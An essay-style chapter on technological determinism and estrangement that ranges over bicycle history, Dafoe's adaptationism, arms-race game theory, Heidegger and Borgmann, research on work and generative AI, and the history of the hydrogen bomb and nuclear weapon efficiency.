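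Manufacturers tried many designs before they settled on the low "safety" bicycle, with two wheels of similar size and a chain. Pinch and Bijker argue that there was no single problem for the best design to solve until the various groups agreed on what a bicycle was for. They therefore deny that manufacturers had been working towards the most efficient machine all along.

John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888, and its makers offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tyre ridiculous. They adopted it after riders using air tyres began to win races, because they did care about speed. Efficiency therefore helped to settle the matter once a group had decided to count speed, just as the result in the home-care table depended on what managers decided to count. The case contradicts the claim that the most efficient design wins regardless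 of what people want from it.

The history of the bicycle is weaker evidence about technology in general. Bicycle makers competed for riders, who could choose the design they liked. Young men's preference for high-wheeled bicycles did not put their country at risk of conquest by its neighbours.

### Dafoe's adaptationism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe noted in 2015 that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse. He proposed using it for claims that give more weight to technology's tendency to develop autonomously and its tendency to shape society. These claims vary in degree, and a person can accept one tendency while doubting the other. For example, someone might think that planners could have built very different cities, but that residents must now organise their lives around the ones they have. That person believes that technology shapes society, but not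 that it is autonomous.

The rival accounts disagree about how strong these tendencies are. Ellul thinks both are strong. Hughes thinks that society does most of the shaping while a system is young, and that the system becomes more independent as it grows. Pinch and Bijker see little autonomy in the development of the bicycle, but their view is compatible with bicycles later changing how people lived.

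Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could each be right within limits, the most important being the scale of the analysis. Hughes's comparison of cities illustrates this. In Berlin and Chicago, dominant companies came to run large power stations, while London's local authorities protected dozens of small suppliers that used different voltages and frequencies. A historian studying London in 1910 would find political influence throughout the city's electricity supply, while someone comparing industrial countries in 1850 and 1950 would find that all of them had electrified. Even Britain's system became more like those elsewhere after Parliament legislated for a national grid in 1926.

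Dafoe proposed military–economic adaptationism to explain the larger pattern. People may invent and try almost anything, but military and economic competition limits which technologies and institutions can last. A country that adopts methods too weak to compete will lose wars or trade to stronger rivals unless it copies theirs first.

Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 show how this can work. The Prussian army combined mass conscription with a professional general staff and careful use of railways. France and Russia brought in broader conscription within a few years, and Japan set up a general staff in 1878. Russia's ministers wanted to avoid a defeat like Austria's or France's, and had not come to share Prussia's purposes. The example also shows why Dafoe includes institutions, since a general staff, like Lancaster's schools, is not a machine.

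Selection can work even if nobody learns from a rival. Suppose that firms using a new method produce 10% of an industry's output, and that their output grows by 5% a year while everyone else's stays the same. After five years they produce about 12%, a change a visitor would hardly notice. After fifty years they produce 56%, although no firm has switched methods. A visitor who watched for five years would mainly see managers making decisions for their own reasons, but the change over fifty years would look like a law of development.

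### A game with two players

A simple game shows how rivals who do watch each other can make choices that lead to a result neither wants. Two neighbouring countries, North and South, are each deciding whether to adopt an expensive new kind of army. The numbers rank the results for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with North's number first in each pair.

| | South holds back | South adopts |
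|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South holds back, North gets 3 by holding back and 4 by adopting. If South adopts, North gets 1 by holding back and 2 by adopting. North therefore does better by adopting whatever South does, and South is in the same position. So both adopt and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

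In this game, the rulers of North can know exactly what their farms and families will lose to the army, regret it, and adopt it anyway. No player is careless about ends, mistaken about the figures or devoted to efficiency. As with the school that dropped its music lessons, better judgement on one side alone would not help. The game gives a reason why people's intentions might make no difference, which Ellul's automatism lacked. It could also explain the council's behaviour, if councils that pay more for care have to raise taxes and then lose residents and businesses to neighbouring areas.

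The result depends on the two countries choosing only once. If they face the choice every year, each can threaten to adopt permanently as soon as the other does. Suppose the numbers are now amounts, so that a 4 is worth one more than a 3. A country that breaks the truce then gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If it values each year's result at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, its later losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 whenever *d* is at least one half. Restraint can then last between two purely selfish countries, provided that each can quickly see what the other is doing and that one year's lead isn't enough to win for good.

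Sometimes there is no dilemma even in a single round. Suppose that adopting alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the army is little use against a neighbour with a decent militia. If South holds back, North does better to hold back as well, since 3 is more than 2.5. If South adopts, North still does better to adopt. Each ruler's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the other to do. Taylor Dotson (2015) examines how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. Such a belief makes no difference in the original game, but here a confident prediction that everyone will adopt could be enough to make everyone do so.

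Adoption can also be good for both sides. If both countries got 3.5 from adopting, each would still adopt regardless of what the other did, and both would end up better off than before. Bakers who compete to make cheaper bread may be in this position. The game shows that competition can lead people to an outcome they don't want, but whether it has done so in a given case depends on the payoffs, which critics and admirers of technology seldom estimate.

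### Is it technology or competition?

Dafoe presents his account as a special case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which can also include the social constructivists. In this theory, people produce a variety of technologies, and selection pressures determine which ones last. The pressure came largely from riders' preferences in the case of bicycles and from the danger of defeat in the case of armies. On this view, Pinch and Bijker disagree with Dafoe more about which pressures are strongest than about how selection works, and the strongest pressures may differ between the two cases.

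This resolves much of the dispute, but determinists can use "scale" to excuse failed predictions. If a prediction fails in one town, they can say that the town was too small, and if it fails over twenty years, that the period was too short. To avoid this, they would have to state in advance the area and period that the prediction covers. A prediction of electrification by 1950 would pass such a test, but Ellul's claim that technique absorbs every human activity is too vague to be tested.

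Small-scale choices also matter to the people who live with them. The English towns whose councils delayed electricity eventually got it, but residents who died in the meantime never did. If planners in one country build suburbs where people need a car, and planners in another build around railway stations, competition allows both approaches. Both countries may prosper, but their citizens will lead different lives. Anyone who wants to know how people should live has good reason to care about these differences, which a large-scale history averages out.

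Military competition may leave more room for political choice than the talk of survival suggests. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies such as steam engines and electricity affect military strength broadly, after a delay, and partly by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. A country that is slow to electrify its farms will not lose next year's war because of it. This kind of selection is loose and leaves decades for politics to settle the details. Selection may be much tighter for a weapon that gives an immediate advantage, but Melman's objection that officials order weapons and can hide behind arguments about survival is strongest there.

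On Dafoe's account, the rivalry is the main thing that escapes control. Technology adds to it by giving rivals new ways to get ahead, and Winner's linked requirements and Hughes's sunk investments make it harder for them to withdraw once they have started. But competition can equally impose things that aren't machines, such as conscription, longer working hours or lower taxes. Without serious rivals, the same inventions might lie unused or serve other purposes. If that is right, step 3 is true of some technologies for a reason that Ellul didn't emphasise, and a general campaign against efficiency would be aimed at the wrong thing.

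The game also raises a problem for the argument's second step, that technical development selects for efficiency alone. When North and South both adopt, each gets 2, but each could have had 3. Economists would call this outcome inefficient, since both could be better off at nobody's expense. This is true even if North gets the most soldiers for every coin it spends on its new army. Competition has selected for an advantage over South, which South has then cancelled by buying the same army.

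## Does technology built for efficiency estrange people from their lives and from nature?

The two steps of the argument still to be tested are the claims that technology comes to serve no purpose that people hold (step 4) and that people and nature count in it only as inputs (step 5). Critics usually support both by pointing to estrangement, or alienation, in which people no longer recognise their own purposes in what they make, do or live among. The word covers several complaints: that people find their work pointless, that they lose touch with the things they use and with one another, and that they come to see a forest or a river only as a stock of material.

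A person can have one of these troubles without the others. A nurse on a ward full of monitors may never doubt the purpose of her work, though she spends more of her shift looking at screens than at patients. A logger may hate his job but love the forest. Widespread pointless work would be evidence for step 4, and a society that saw rivers only as stock would be evidence for step 5. Loss of contact fits neither step well, since central heating serves its owners' ends even if they lost something when they gave up the fire.

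### The gardener and the well-sweep

A very old version of the complaint appears in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese Daoist classic whose earliest parts probably date from the fourth century BC. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man watering his field. The man has dug a tunnel down to the water in a well, and he climbs in and out with a jug. *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* translates the description of this work as much effort for "a meagre result". Zigong recommends a well-sweep, a wooden lever, heavy at the back and light at the front, which raises water with little effort. In Legge's nineteenth-century translation, *The Texts of Taoism*, Zigong says it can water a hundred plots in a day.

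The gardener looks angry and then laughs. He already knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher told him that people who have machines develop machine-like concerns, and that these give them a "machine heart" (*ji xin*), which destroys their simplicity and peace of mind. The word *ji* can mean a mechanism, such as a crossbow trigger, or a cunning scheme, so a machine heart is a calculating one.

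The gardener rejects the lever because he fears that the habit of looking for the easier way would spread from the well to the rest of his life, not because he thinks it would harm his crop. Carlyle similarly feared that people were growing mechanical in head and heart. But the story contains no evidence that the habit would spread. A farmer could use a well-sweep and still be generous to his neighbours. The gardener also uses a jug and a tunnel, and he doesn't explain why a lever corrupts people when a jug does not. Later in the story, Confucius remarks that the gardener looks after what is inside him and neglects what is outside, though readers disagree about whether the author shares this view.

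The old man can at least choose to accept the meagre result himself, and nothing in the story suggests that he has hungry children or a landlord who sets the rent by what other farms produce.

### Heidegger and the Rhine

Martin Heidegger made the most influential version of the complaint that technology estranges people from nature in *The Question Concerning Technology*, a lecture he published in 1954. He accepted that technology is a means to human ends but thought this description superficial, because technology is also a way of "revealing", a way in which things show themselves to people as one sort of thing or another. A Greek silversmith who made a chalice for a sacrifice brought silver, a shape and a purpose together and let the chalice appear. Modern technology, he wrote, "challenges" nature to supply energy that people can extract and store. An old windmill turned when the wind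 blew and stored nothing, whereas coal lies in a stockpile until a factory needs steam, and everyone involved aims at "the maximum yield at the minimum expense".

Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. The plant's engineers dammed the river so that its pressure would turn turbines, which drove generators that fed a network of cables. Heidegger thought this made the river part of the plant, and that it was misleading to say the plant had been built into the river. In his view, the Rhine was now a supplier of water power, a role determined by the power station. He contrasted it with the Rhine in a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin.

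Heidegger called whatever stands ready for use in this way "standing-reserve" (*Bestand*). An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve because every part of it is ready for take-off. He called the outlook in which everything appears as standing-reserve "enframing" (*Gestell*). Because enframing is an outlook, it differs from both machines and Ellul's technique, which is a set of methods. Heidegger thought it was already present in modern physics, long before power stations. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025), people who see everything in this way may lose the ability to see a forest as sacred and not only as a source of wood.

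The historical contrast is weaker than Heidegger suggested. Medieval millers stored water behind dams, and timber merchants floated enormous rafts down the Rhine long before anyone built a turbine there. His theory is also hard to test. He anticipated the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and replied that it is one only as an object for tour groups sent by the holiday industry, which leaves out people who go alone to sit by the water.

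In 1987 the countries along the Rhine agreed on a clean-up programme that included bringing back the salmon, and fish passes opened at the Iffezheim power station in 2000 and at Gambsheim in 2006. Both stations use the river as an input, but people also spent money there on something other than electricity, so the word "only" makes step 5 false for the kind of place Heidegger chose to illustrate it. A follower of Heidegger could answer that officials who set targets for salmon are managing one more stock. But if damming a river and repairing it both count as enframing, the term no longer helps anyone choose between them.

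Heidegger did not fully accept step 5 for people either. He saw a warning in phrases such as "human resources", and in the forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now works, whether he knows it or not, for the paper industry. Yet he held that people never become mere standing-reserve, because they take part in the ordering. His account gives no way to compare the purposes for which they do it. Heidegger had joined the Nazi party in 1933, and in a 1949 version of the lecture he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. That claim sets aside the most important differences between farming and mass murder. The published text keeps only the remark about agriculture.

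### The technocratic paradigm

Pope Francis made a related criticism in his encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015), but he held people responsible. He first gave thanks for technology, which had remedied countless evils. He then criticized the "technocratic paradigm", an outlook he described by drawing on the theologian Romano Guardini. People had always intervened in nature, he wrote, but for a long time they worked with what it offered. Now they try to extract everything they can and assume the supply is unlimited. Francis thought the same outlook dominated economics and politics, and that businesses adopt new technology for profit with little regard for its harm. He also regarded work as part of the meaning of life and did not want technical progress to replace more and more of it. Still, he insisted that people are free to limit and direct technology, citing cooperatives of small producers that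 had chosen less polluting methods.

Leo XIV took up the term "technocratic paradigm" in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026. He uses it to describe deciding personal, social and economic questions by efficiency, control and profit alone. He argues that making any single dimension of life absolute unbalances the whole. This also applies to aims that everybody approves of, such as safety, since parents who made it absolute would never let a child climb a tree. That makes it a better argument than a general attack on efficiency.

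The argument resembles the explanation that blames an incomplete measure, but it adds that a complete measure can also produce a lopsided result. Suppose the home-care agency gives its carer one point for each visit and two points for each hour of conversation. In six hours she could make 8 visits of 45 minutes, each including half an hour of conversation, and earn 8 + 8 = 16 points, or make 24 visits of 15 minutes with no conversation and earn 24. A carer who wants the highest total will therefore drop conversation even though it earns points.

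If conversation earned five points an hour, the longer visits would score higher, 28 to 24, but the agency cannot work out the right weight for conversation from the score. It needs a separate idea of what good care is. The popes take theirs from a Christian account of the human person. People who don't share that account may still agree with them about the carer, but they will need their own reasons.

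### Borgmann's hearth

The American philosopher Albert Borgmann, who learned from Heidegger, asked what changes when a family replaces a wood-burning stove with central heating in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of his 1984 book. To heat a house in Montana a century earlier, someone had to fell trees, saw and split the logs, stack them, and build a fire each morning. The heat didn't reach every room, and the stove could burn the house down. Borgmann says central heating makes warmth "available", meaning people can have it instantly, everywhere, safely and easily.

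Borgmann thought the wood stove provided much more than warmth. The family gathered around it, and its coldness marked the start of the day. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. This work taught them skills and kept them in touch with the seasons. Borgmann calls such an object a "thing", which people cannot separate from its surroundings or from their dealings with it. A "device" supplies one commodity, such as warmth, and relieves people of everything else. Its machinery is hidden, and engineers can replace it completely without changing the commodity, as when they swap a coal furnace for a gas one. He uses the term "device paradigm" for the pattern in which devices replace things throughout ordinary life.

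Borgmann's example from working life is George Sturt, an English wheelwright whose shop built farm carts to suit the soil of a particular farm, the slope of a hill and the customer's horses, often to a sixteenth of an inch. Sturt wrote that after he brought in machines, work became "less interesting to the workman, although far more sure in its results". He also described the old relationship between master and men as kindly, but he was the master, and his men might have described it differently.

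Borgmann's complaint is more careful than Jünger's charge of perfection without purpose. A boiler has a purpose and serves it better than the stove did. But Borgmann argues that the stove also served ends that nobody had listed, because they were by-products of the chores. Families who compared the two on warmth and labour would reasonably have chosen the boiler, and noticed only later that they now spent their evenings in separate rooms. The measure was again incomplete, though here no manager had imposed it.

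### Is this nostalgia?

Several critics have accused Borgmann of romanticising the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* attributes the charge to Nancy Manikko, Pieter Tijmes, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Topi Heikkerö, who argue that a campfire lit for pleasure today is not comparable to a hearth that a family had to keep burning to survive. Whether a household chore brings a family together also depends a good deal on who does it. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan points out in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that iron stoves burned less wood than open fireplaces. This mainly saved work for the men who chopped the wood, while women still had to cook and now had a stove to clean.

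Carrying water shows the difficulty most clearly. *The Path to Power* (1982), Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, describes farms in the Texas Hill Country before electricity. A family of five used about 200 gallons of water a day, and the average well was 253 feet from the house. Pumping and carrying a year's supply took 63 eight-hour days and 1,750 miles of walking, and women did much of it. The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* did similar work, but he was free to use a well-sweep and refused, while these women had no such choice. Electric pumps relieved them of exhausting labour that few of them can have missed.

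Household machines did not lead directly to more free time. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009) that American women of prime working age did about 6 hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, although running water, electricity and washing machines spread in that period. Their housework fell by another 12 hours by 2005, while men's rose by 13 hours over the century. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007) that leisure rose between 1965 and 2003, by roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 for women. Appliances made this gain possible, but it also depended on how clean people expected a house to be and who they thought should clean it.

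Borgmann answered the charge of nostalgia by saying that he never wanted all the old burdens back. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted dying of cholera as a bad burden and cooking a meal for friends as a good one. He thought technology had mostly done good between about 1850 and 1950, when it supplied clean water, warmth and safety, and that it had since supplied trivial comforts instead. He treated things and devices as the ends of a continuum. In *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, he accepted consuming ready-made goods in some parts of life so long as people made room for more engaging practices in others.

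This answers the charge but leaves open how much people have lost. Verbeek separates the effort an activity takes from the meaning it has. A CD player doesn't require the years of practice that an instrument does, but it lets many more people listen closely to music. Anyone who misses a fire can usually still light one. A practice is harder to recover when it needs other people. One farmer willing to pay extra for a cart that suits his hill can't keep a wheelwright in business, and a parent who cooks dinner can't make the rest of the family come home for it.

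### Do people find their work pointless?

If step 4 were true of modern economies in general, many workers should say that their work serves no purpose. The anthropologist David Graeber claimed that they do, and suggested that well over a third of workers might consider their own jobs pointless. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022) tested this in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, using large surveys of working conditions in Europe. The share of employees who said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work was 7.8% in 2005, 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015. The feeling was more common among people whose managers treated them badly. People may exaggerate how useful they are, but the share was low and falling while offices and factories automated a great deal.

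Useful work can still be miserable, and the kind of technology affects how miserable it is. The sociologist Robert Blauner compared four American industries in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964). Printers, who still worked as craftsmen, were the least alienated. Textile workers were more alienated, and car assembly workers were the most alienated, each repeating one small operation at the speed of the line. Alienation was lower in chemical plants, where automatic processes did the routine work and employees walked about checking them. The chemical plants were the most automated of the four, so efficient machinery alone cannot explain the misery of the assembly line.

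Newer evidence from factories shows a small average harm. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) combined surveys of workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries with figures on industrial robots from 2005 to 2021. It used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of robots from other changes in the same industries. Doubling the number of robots lowered workers' reported meaning and independence by about 1% each. Workers with repetitive tasks accounted for most of the decline, as Blauner's comparison would suggest.

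Software can now direct people as closely as an assembly line once did, but its effects on workers vary. In *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019), Wood, Graham and colleagues interviewed 107 and surveyed 679 online workers in six countries of Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, who found jobs through platforms that ranked them by algorithm. The platforms did not dictate how they worked, and they reported a good deal of freedom and variety. Many also reported low pay, isolation, irregular hours and exhaustion, because they had to compete for each job and keep their ratings high, and this competition often determined how long they worked.

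### Generative AI and motivation

Wu and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) ran the best-known experiments on motivation and generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Across four studies, more than 3,500 people did office tasks such as writing an email or a performance review, some with AI and some without, and then did a different task without AI. According to the researchers' own summary, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* (2025), the AI improved the work. But when people who had used it moved on to the second task, their motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same among people who had worked without AI throughout.

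The researchers think that AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. Their results could also mean that AI removed drudgery and so made working without it feel more tedious, as washing by hand does to someone who has used a washing machine. Participants felt less in control while they used the AI. They regained that feeling when they worked alone but enjoyed the work less, which suggests that losing control was not the whole problem.

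The experiments also measured something milder than estrangement. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reported them in *Fortune* under a headline about employees becoming bored with their jobs, but the participants had done a couple of short tasks. *The dark side of Gen-AI-assisted clinical work collaboration* defines alienation at work as experiencing work as detached, shaped from outside and lacking in meaning, and distinguishes it from temporary dissatisfaction. To detect alienation, researchers would have to follow people in their real jobs for months.

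Other studies suggest that how people and AI divide the work matters more than whether AI is involved. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that several arrangements saved time, but that people who were passive in the early, creative stage could be less satisfied and produce worse work. Better writers may lose the most when the software takes over that stage. In the two experiments in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, people's sense of living well was highest when they shared a task with AI, and lower when either side did most of it. The participants were users of a service, so the result may not apply to employees.

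*Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, partly because employees found the work more meaningful. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching raised students' motivation. Correlations in workplace surveys are hard to interpret, because employees who already enjoy their jobs may be more willing to try new tools. But it is equally hard to conclude from these findings that AI drains work of its purpose. If software writes up a carer's notes, she may gain time to sit with a client, or her agency may add another visit.

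### Simondon's opposite diagnosis

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon thought that critics of technology had misunderstood the source of estrangement. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he argued that "culture does not understand the machine" because it treats each machine as a closed block that repeats the same movements. He thought that machines could be adjusted and connected to other machines, and that they needed people to look after those connections. On this view, people who fear machines and people who worship them make the same mistake. His contemporary Günther Anders, by contrast, thought that people felt ashamed beside their own flawless products.

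Simondon's theory of alienation also competes with Marx's. Barthélémy (2012), in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, explains that Simondon criticised Marx for overlooking a physical and mental alienation that lies deeper than the private ownership of factories. A passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work traces this alienation to work itself and treats the alienation Marx described as one form of it. A man who only feeds parts into a press is cut off from the machine whether a capitalist or the state owns it. If he could also adjust it, repair it and see how it fits into the rest of the plant, he would relate to it differently. Simondon's remedy was a programme of teaching, described in *Introduction to Simondon*, that was meant to bring technology back into culture.

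Borgmann considered the objection that people are estranged from devices only because they don't understand them. He replied that a microcomputer's circuits are too small and complex for anyone to repair, and that even most programmers don't know how they work. Better scientific education would help people understand devices, but it would not exercise their hands, or let them learn about the maker as they could from one of Sturt's carts.

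Each of them is persuasive about different machines. Simondon's remedy would help the owner of a bicycle a lot and the owner of a phone very little. Neither says enough about manufacturers, who decide how open a machine can be to its owner. American farmers who had repaired tractors all their lives understood their machines well enough and wanted to engage with them, but found that newer models needed software that John Deere supplied only to its dealers. In 2023 Colorado passed a law requiring makers of farm equipment to give owners the parts, software and manuals they need for repairs.

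## Did nuclear weapons outrun the purposes they were built for?

Nuclear weapons are the critics' best evidence for step 4, the claim that technology comes to serve no end that people hold. Hardly anyone wanted an all-out nuclear war, yet by 1986 governments owned about 70,000 of these weapons. Critics often add that physicists built the hydrogen bomb simply because they could, citing J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark that its design was "technically sweet". The American government has since released many of the documents behind the decision to build it, so historians can check both claims.

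### The committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted to respond by building a "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of hydrogen atoms, and release far more energy. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), what to do. Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. None of the eight members who met that October would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super.

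The committee was not against nuclear weapons. In the same report, it urged the Commission to look into producing more fissionable material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. The Super might have held this work back. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Commission from 1950, later testified that pursuing it might have meant giving up 20 to 80 plutonium bombs and still have failed. The committee gave an imaginative effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but thought only a full test could show whether the weapon worked.

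It was also unclear whether the Super would be efficient. The committee could not tell whether it would be cheaper or more expensive than atomic bombs by the "strict criteria of damage area per dollar", so a government that wanted the most destruction for its money had no clear reason to choose it. Part of the reason is that the area a blast damages grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy damages 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area, and one with 100 times the energy damages about 22 times the area. The committee estimated that the Super would damage 20 to 100 times the area an atomic bomb did. Ten bombs of 100 kilotons (each equal to 100,000 tons of TNT) would therefore damage about twice as much ground as a single bomb of 1,000 kilotons.

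The committee also doubted that such a large weapon could have a legitimate purpose. Six members, including Oppenheimer, warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote separately that it "goes far beyond any military objective". They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge, and thought that outsiders could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

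In terms of the game between North and South, the six members denied that there was a dilemma. They argued that if the Soviet Union built the Super and used it, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its stock of atomic bombs, so a country that held back alone would not be defenceless.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb weighed the consequences differently. The physicist Luis Alvarez testified in 1954 that his "overpowering reason" for backing it had been the fear of waking one day to pictures of a hydrogen bomb explosion off the coast of Siberia, as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported. President Truman sided with the supporters. On 31 January 1950, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the Commission to keep working on every kind of atomic weapon, and he made clear that this covered the hydrogen bomb. The State Department official Gordon Arneson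 later recalled that, at a meeting that morning, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When told that they could, he said that in that case there was no choice.

The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought Truman was right about the Russians, and wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. But the committee's other argument did not depend on Soviet goodwill. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. In November 1952 the United States tested a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With such weapons it could probably have waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb test and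 then caught up, so Truman may have had more time than he thought.

### What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

When Truman made his decision, nobody had a workable design. Teller's original idea was to heat one end of a tube of fusion fuel with an atomic bomb and hope that the burning would spread. Calculations in 1950 made this look increasingly hopeless. In the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using radiation from the atomic bomb to squeeze a separate capsule of fuel before igniting it. The first test of their design, in November 1952, released 10.4 megatons, about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

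Oppenheimer spoke of this design in April 1954, when a board of the Atomic Energy Commission was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. One charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's order. To explain why he had found the bomb abhorrent in 1949 but accepted it by 1951, he said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only once they have succeeded. He doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it learned by 1951.

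Under cross-examination, he made the point again. He said the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", so people could argue that they would not want it even if they could have it. The new design, he said, was so technically sweet that nobody could argue about that side of it, and only the military, political and humane questions of what to do with the bomb remained.

Oppenheimer's remark can partly be read as an admission that technology compels its makers, since he was describing how scientists put off the question of purpose and said they had done the same with the atomic bomb. But Truman approved the work more than a year before the design Oppenheimer called "sweet" existed, so the design cannot explain his decision. At most it explains why scientists who had objected stopped objecting. Oppenheimer also had good reason to present his change of mind as a technical one, because the board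 suspected him of obstructing the programme on moral or political grounds. By "sweet" he meant that the idea would work, not that it was efficient. At that stage the test device was as big as a small building, and no aircraft could carry it.

### What the designers measured

Designers did pursue efficiency, with great success. They usually measured it by the yield-to-weight ratio, the energy a weapon releases per kilogram of its weight. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, compared this ratio across the American stockpile. Most of the yields and weights below are his. The last column uses the two-thirds rule to find the blast area per kilogram, with the Hiroshima bomb set to 1.

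| Weapon | Yield (kilotons) | Weight (kg) | Kilotons per kg | Blast area per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Boy, Hiroshima, 1945 | 15 | 4,400 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Fat Man, Nagasaki, 1945 | 20 | 4,700 | 0.004 | 1.1 |
| Mk-41 bomb, 1960 | 25,000 | about 4,800 | 5.2 | 130 |
| Soviet "Tsar Bomba", 1961, full design yield | 100,000 | 27,000 | 3.7 | 58 |
| W76 submarine warhead, 1978 | 100 | 164 | 0.6 | 95 |

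The first two rows show that a bomb's efficiency depends on how it is measured. Little Boy split about 1.3% of its uranium and Fat Man about 15% of its plutonium, so Fat Man used its scarce material more than ten times as efficiently. But its yield per kilogram of total weight was barely higher, because the explosives and casing that squeezed the plutonium were so heavy.

By 1960 the yield of nuclear weapons per kilogram of weight had risen about 1,500-fold. The weapons designer Theodore Taylor thought in 1987 that about 6 kilotons per kilogram was close to the practical limit. If the United States had chosen its weapons for this kind of efficiency, the Mk-41 should have replaced its rivals. The country deployed more than 500 of these bombs, according to NTI's *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, but retired the last of them in 1976 and relied increasingly on warheads such as the W76, which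 had about an eighth of the Mk-41's yield per kilogram.

The W76 does much better in the last column, where it beats the Tsar Bomba, and it is light enough for a submarine to carry many of them. The other reason for the change was accuracy. A missile's chance of destroying a buried silo depends on roughly *Y*^(2/3)/*D*², where *Y* is the warhead's yield and *D* is the distance by which it typically misses. Halving *D* quadruples this figure. Achieving the same increase through yield alone would take a warhead eight times as powerful, since 8^(2/3) = 4. Once missiles became accurate, a very large warhead was mostly a waste of weight.

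*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, argues that missiles became more accurate because particular organisations sought accuracy, not as a natural result of technical progress. The US Navy's first Polaris missiles could miss by a few kilometres, which hardly mattered to officers who wanted a force that would survive an attack and then strike cities. The Air Force wanted to hit Soviet missile sites, so it paid for better guidance, encouraged by laboratories whose reputation and income depended on accuracy. The Navy adopted the same goal only later. Airlines bought similar guidance systems for their aircraft, found them accurate enough, and asked for reliability and lower cost instead.

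MacKenzie concluded that accuracy improved because powerful institutions expected it to and invested accordingly. His comparison with airlines refutes the idea that guidance engineering can develop in only one direction. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that rivalry drove the improvement, since airlines had no enemy silos to hit and Soviet missiles also became more accurate. The bombs and the missiles both count against the word "alone" in step 2, because officers and designers changed the ratio they were trying to improve when they changed their minds about what the weapon was for.

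### More weapons than targets

At the time of the committee's report, the United States had fewer atomic bombs than it planned to use. A war plan of late 1949 called for 220 bombs on 104 Soviet cities, with another 72 in reserve, when the country had about 170. By the end of 1960 it had about 18,600. The first integrated plan for nuclear war, which took effect the following year, assigned about 3,200 weapons to some 1,060 targets. In eleven years the stockpile had grown more than a hundredfold, while the number of targets had grown about tenfold.

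Those two figures exaggerate the surplus. Many of the other 15,000 weapons were for purposes outside the plan, such as shooting down bombers, sinking submarines or stopping tanks in Germany. Officers had even found a use for a nuclear land mine that one soldier could carry. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* gives its weight as 58.5 pounds and its lowest yield as 10 tons of TNT. At that setting, its yield per kilogram was about one-ninth of Little Boy's.

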